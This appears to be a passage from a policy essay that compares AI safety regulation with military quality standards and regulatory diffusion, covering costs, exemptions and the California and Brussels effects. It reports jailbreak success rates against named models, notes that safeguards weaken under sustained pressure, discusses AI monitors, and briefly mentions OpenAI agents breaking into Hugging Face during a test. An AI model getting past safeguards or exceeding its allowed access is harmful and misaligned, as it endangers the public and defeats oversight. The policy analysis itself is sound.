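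The same claim implies that every other government has a smaller team, including that of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. In 2025 the Pentagon roughly halved the staff of its operational test office while preparing to buy much more AI. If the Financial Times was right about OpenAI's preparedness team, developers can also lose specialists quickly.

AI may make up for some of this shortage. AISI's cheating monitor reads more records than its staff could, and OpenAI uses automated investigators similarly. People with considerable skill still have to check the monitors. Otherwise an organisation could meet a monitoring standard with software that rarely raises an alarm, and nobody there would know whether the lack of alarms meant that the models were behaving well.

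Evaluators' independence is another difficulty. According to Faisal, Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to the companies it ranks. Contractors did not pay the government representatives who enforced MIL-Q-9858A.

### Exemptions for the most dangerous uses

When Perry loosened the rules for nearly everything else, he left the standards for naval reactors unchanged, and a single office kept the power to enforce them.

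Civilian AI rules partly follow this pattern. The developers' frameworks reserve their strictest safeguards for models that could help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. These safeguards still fail more often than a reactor engineer would tolerate. Gray Swan reports that single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and 95 percent against Neon. A developer may block the account long before then, although Gray Swan also found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

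Perry's exemption kept demanding standards in place where an accident would be worst, but the exemptions for military AI remove them from some of the most dangerous work. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy removes suppliers' restrictions on uses that could include choosing whom to kill. Armed forces must still follow the laws of war and their own testing rules, but AI has no equivalent of the naval reactor office, which has its own engineers, backing in law and the authority to refuse.

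### A fixed cost over a billion users

Military electronics were expensive partly because the fixed cost of screening was spread over so few parts. Much of the work on an AI standard, such as designing tests and training classifiers, also costs about the same no matter how many people use the product.

Satisfying a hypothetical standard costs a fixed $10 million, whatever the volume. For a supplier that makes 1,000 military parts, that is $10,000 per part, plus $20 to test each one. For an AI developer with a billion users, it is one cent per user. Each user also costs $10 a year to serve, and the required safeguard adds 1 percent, or 10 cents a year.

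| | 1,000 military parts | 1 billion AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fixed cost | $10,000 per part | $0.01 per user |
| Additional cost of each unit | $20 per part | $0.10 per user each year |
| Total | $10,020 per part | $0.11 per user in the first year |

At this scale the fixed cost per user is close to zero, so the military buyer has a far stronger reason to drop the standard than the AI developer does. Most of the remaining cost is computing. If the safeguard added 23.7 percent to computing costs, as Anthropic's first classifiers did, it would cost $2.37 per user, or almost $2.4 billion a year in total. Making safeguards cheaper to run will therefore do more to keep them in use than shortening the paperwork.

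The cost of a delay doesn't fall as the number of users grows. If the same developer earns $20 billion a year and a two-week pause costs it 1 percent of that, it loses $200 million, or twenty times the cost of satisfying the standard. This may be why developers have been more willing to keep using their classifiers than to honor their promises to stop.

The fixed cost is also much harder for a small developer to bear. A developer with 100,000 users would have to find $100 per user for that cost alone. Large companies can easily afford a standard like this and might even welcome it, because it keeps competitors out. Critics made a similar criticism of milspecs, which favoured contractors that had already organised their factories around them. California's law addresses this problem by reserving its main duties for large developers.

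### When strict rules spread

Strict rules sometimes spread beyond the places that adopt them. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's limits on car exhaust. Car makers built cleaner cars for California because the market was too large to abandon. They then had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere, and other states later adopted California's limits.

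Anu Bradford, a law professor, developed a similar theory about the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that one jurisdiction's rules become a global norm when five conditions hold. The jurisdiction must have a large market, officials able to enforce the rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Following one standard everywhere must also be cheaper for companies than making a separate product for each market.

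The last condition is the most doubtful for AI. Training a leading model is so expensive that no developer wants to do it twice, so rules on training data or on the model's basic behaviour could spread widely. But developers can easily vary filters, default settings and warnings by country. A company can also keep a product out of a market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-processing models in the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules there.

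*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) nevertheless forecast that parts of the AI Act would spread beyond the EU, especially through large American companies whose systems the Act would classify as high-risk. The forecast was reasonable, but the Commission has since proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and companies have little reason to redesign their products around a rule that may not arrive on time. In 2024 the EU had the market and the political will but not finished technical standards, and its will to enforce the rules on schedule has since weakened.

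The evidence for the California effect is better among American states, since New York changed its AI law to resemble California's. The provisions that spread, on publishing frameworks and reporting incidents, were fairly cheap to comply with. The Orange Book had also spread mostly at its least demanding levels.

Competition can also weaken rules. Writers on regulation call this the "Delaware effect", after the state that attracted companies with corporate law that suited their managers, although scholars still dispute whether shareholders lost by it. Fritz Scharpf, another political scientist, explained in *Governing in Europe* (1999) why the type of rule might determine whether competition weakens or strengthens it. A government can bar products that fail its standards from its market. Rules about how a company makes a product are harder to sustain, because they raise the company's costs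 without necessarily improving the product, and foreign rivals can ignore them.

By this reasoning, rules on what a chatbot tells children should be fairly durable, because the customer can see the result and a country can ban a product that fails. Rules that require monitoring during training are much more vulnerable. Monitoring uses computing power and time, it happens inside the developer's own data centres, and the user gets the same product with or without it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could have objected.

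The government best placed to regulate training is usually the developer's own. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California, so the state has influence over them both as their home and as a large market. The companies could threaten to leave, but moving thousands of researchers would cost far more than publishing a framework and reporting incidents. A law that required long pauses would make that threat more believable.
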